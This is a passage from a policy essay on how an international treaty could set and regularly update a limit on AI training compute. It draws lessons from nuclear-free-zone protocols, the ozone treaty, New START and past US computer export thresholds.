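Lists of controlled chips have the opposite problem, because a fixed performance threshold starts to cover ordinary products as hardware improves. In 1998 US exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations a second to countries such as China. By 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190,000 million because desktop computers had passed the old one. A compute regime therefore has to keep lowering its training limit while it raises or rewrites its chip threshold, and an outside power has to keep accepting both kinds of change.

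The list of outside powers also changes, as Tlatelolco's drafters foresaw. Under Article 29, if a new nuclear power emerges once the treaty is in force for the whole region, members that never waived the outside-power condition can ask to suspend the treaty for themselves until that power ratifies Protocol II. In a compute regime with a falling limit, new powers would appear so often that such a clause would keep the treaty suspended most of the time. A yearly invitation to any state above a set amount of compute would be more practical.

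### Three ways to update the number

The zone protocols all let the outside power decide whether to accept changes to its duties. When South Pacific members amend their treaty, each nuclear power "may" accept the resulting change by writing to the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records. If it does nothing, its old duties continue. The later protocols require a power to say whether it accepts, but set no deadline. This is a small improvement because a government that has to answer must at least discuss the matter.

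The South Pacific rule also applies when the zone grows. The Marshall Islands, which lie north of the original boundary, joined in March 2025. A nuclear power's promise covers "Parties to the Treaty", so it arguably protected the Marshall Islands at once. But the power could reply that the extension changes its duty in a way it has not accepted. This argument would come up every year with a FLOP limit, though it may never come up with a nuclear promise.

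Automatic updating avoids the delay. Parties to the ozone treaty can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party six months later, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The distinction works because a government knows when it joins which chemicals could face tighter limits. An outside power might accept automatic updates to a training limit if it could vote on that limit, even if it had no vote on anything else in the regime.

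When an undertaking has an expiry date, governments must decide whether to renew it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A short term may persuade a cautious government to sign, but it also lets that government leave without notice or explanation by letting the undertaking expire.

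The best arrangement is probably to make the duty permanent and let only the number expire. What happens when the parties fail to agree on a new number then becomes the most important term. If the old limit continues, a power that wants a looser regime only has to stall. If the limit falls by itself, stalling gains it nothing. A clause could read:

> The limit is 10^25 FLOP on the day this Protocol takes effect. Each year the technical panel shall publish the amount of compute then needed to produce the same ability. That amount becomes the limit after ninety days for every party that has not objected in writing. A party that objects keeps its previous limit for one year, shall publish its reasons, and may not object two years in a row.

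Under this clause, an objecting power's limit falls at most a year behind. At the middle rate, that leaves it almost three times too high, compared with more than twenty times after three years under the South Pacific rule. The panel's measurements would become a target for lobbying, and researchers disagree about what "the same ability" means, but the limit would still be less wrong than one left unchanged since the signing.

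### What the evidence supports

Six conditions seem to help an undertaking last. This section lists them by strength of evidence, not by importance.

1. Keeping the promise costs the power little, or less than breaking it. This fits nearly every case, from France's late acceptance of the Pacific testing ban to Russia's seizure of Crimea. The non-use record itself proves little, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.
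2. Other states can see a breach. China's promises held better for complete missiles than for parts, and any neighbour could have detected a French test in the atmosphere. There are only a few such cases, but the Chinese one compares two kinds of export from the same country under the same promises.
3. The parties can update the details without renegotiating the whole promise. The ozone treaty has worked this way for decades, and the old American computer thresholds show what happens to a fixed number. Neither case involved an outside power with a strong military interest in the result.
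4. National law carries out the promise. New Zealand's statute survived American pressure, whereas Congress failed to slow the exit from Open Skies. Laws that regulate companies look more promising than laws that try to restrain a president, but no outside power has yet tested one of them for a region's benefit.
5. A standing institution looks after the undertaking. Officials in several zones believe this strongly, and it makes sense. Almost all the evidence concerns relations among members, however, and outside powers have treated Latin America, with its permanent agency, much as they have treated Central Asia, which has none.
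6. The exit clause is strict. Powers with three-month exits have stayed in just as long as powers with twelve-month ones, and North Korea left when it wanted to. A long notice period is still worth asking for, because it gives members time to prepare, but there is hardly any evidence that it makes a government stay.
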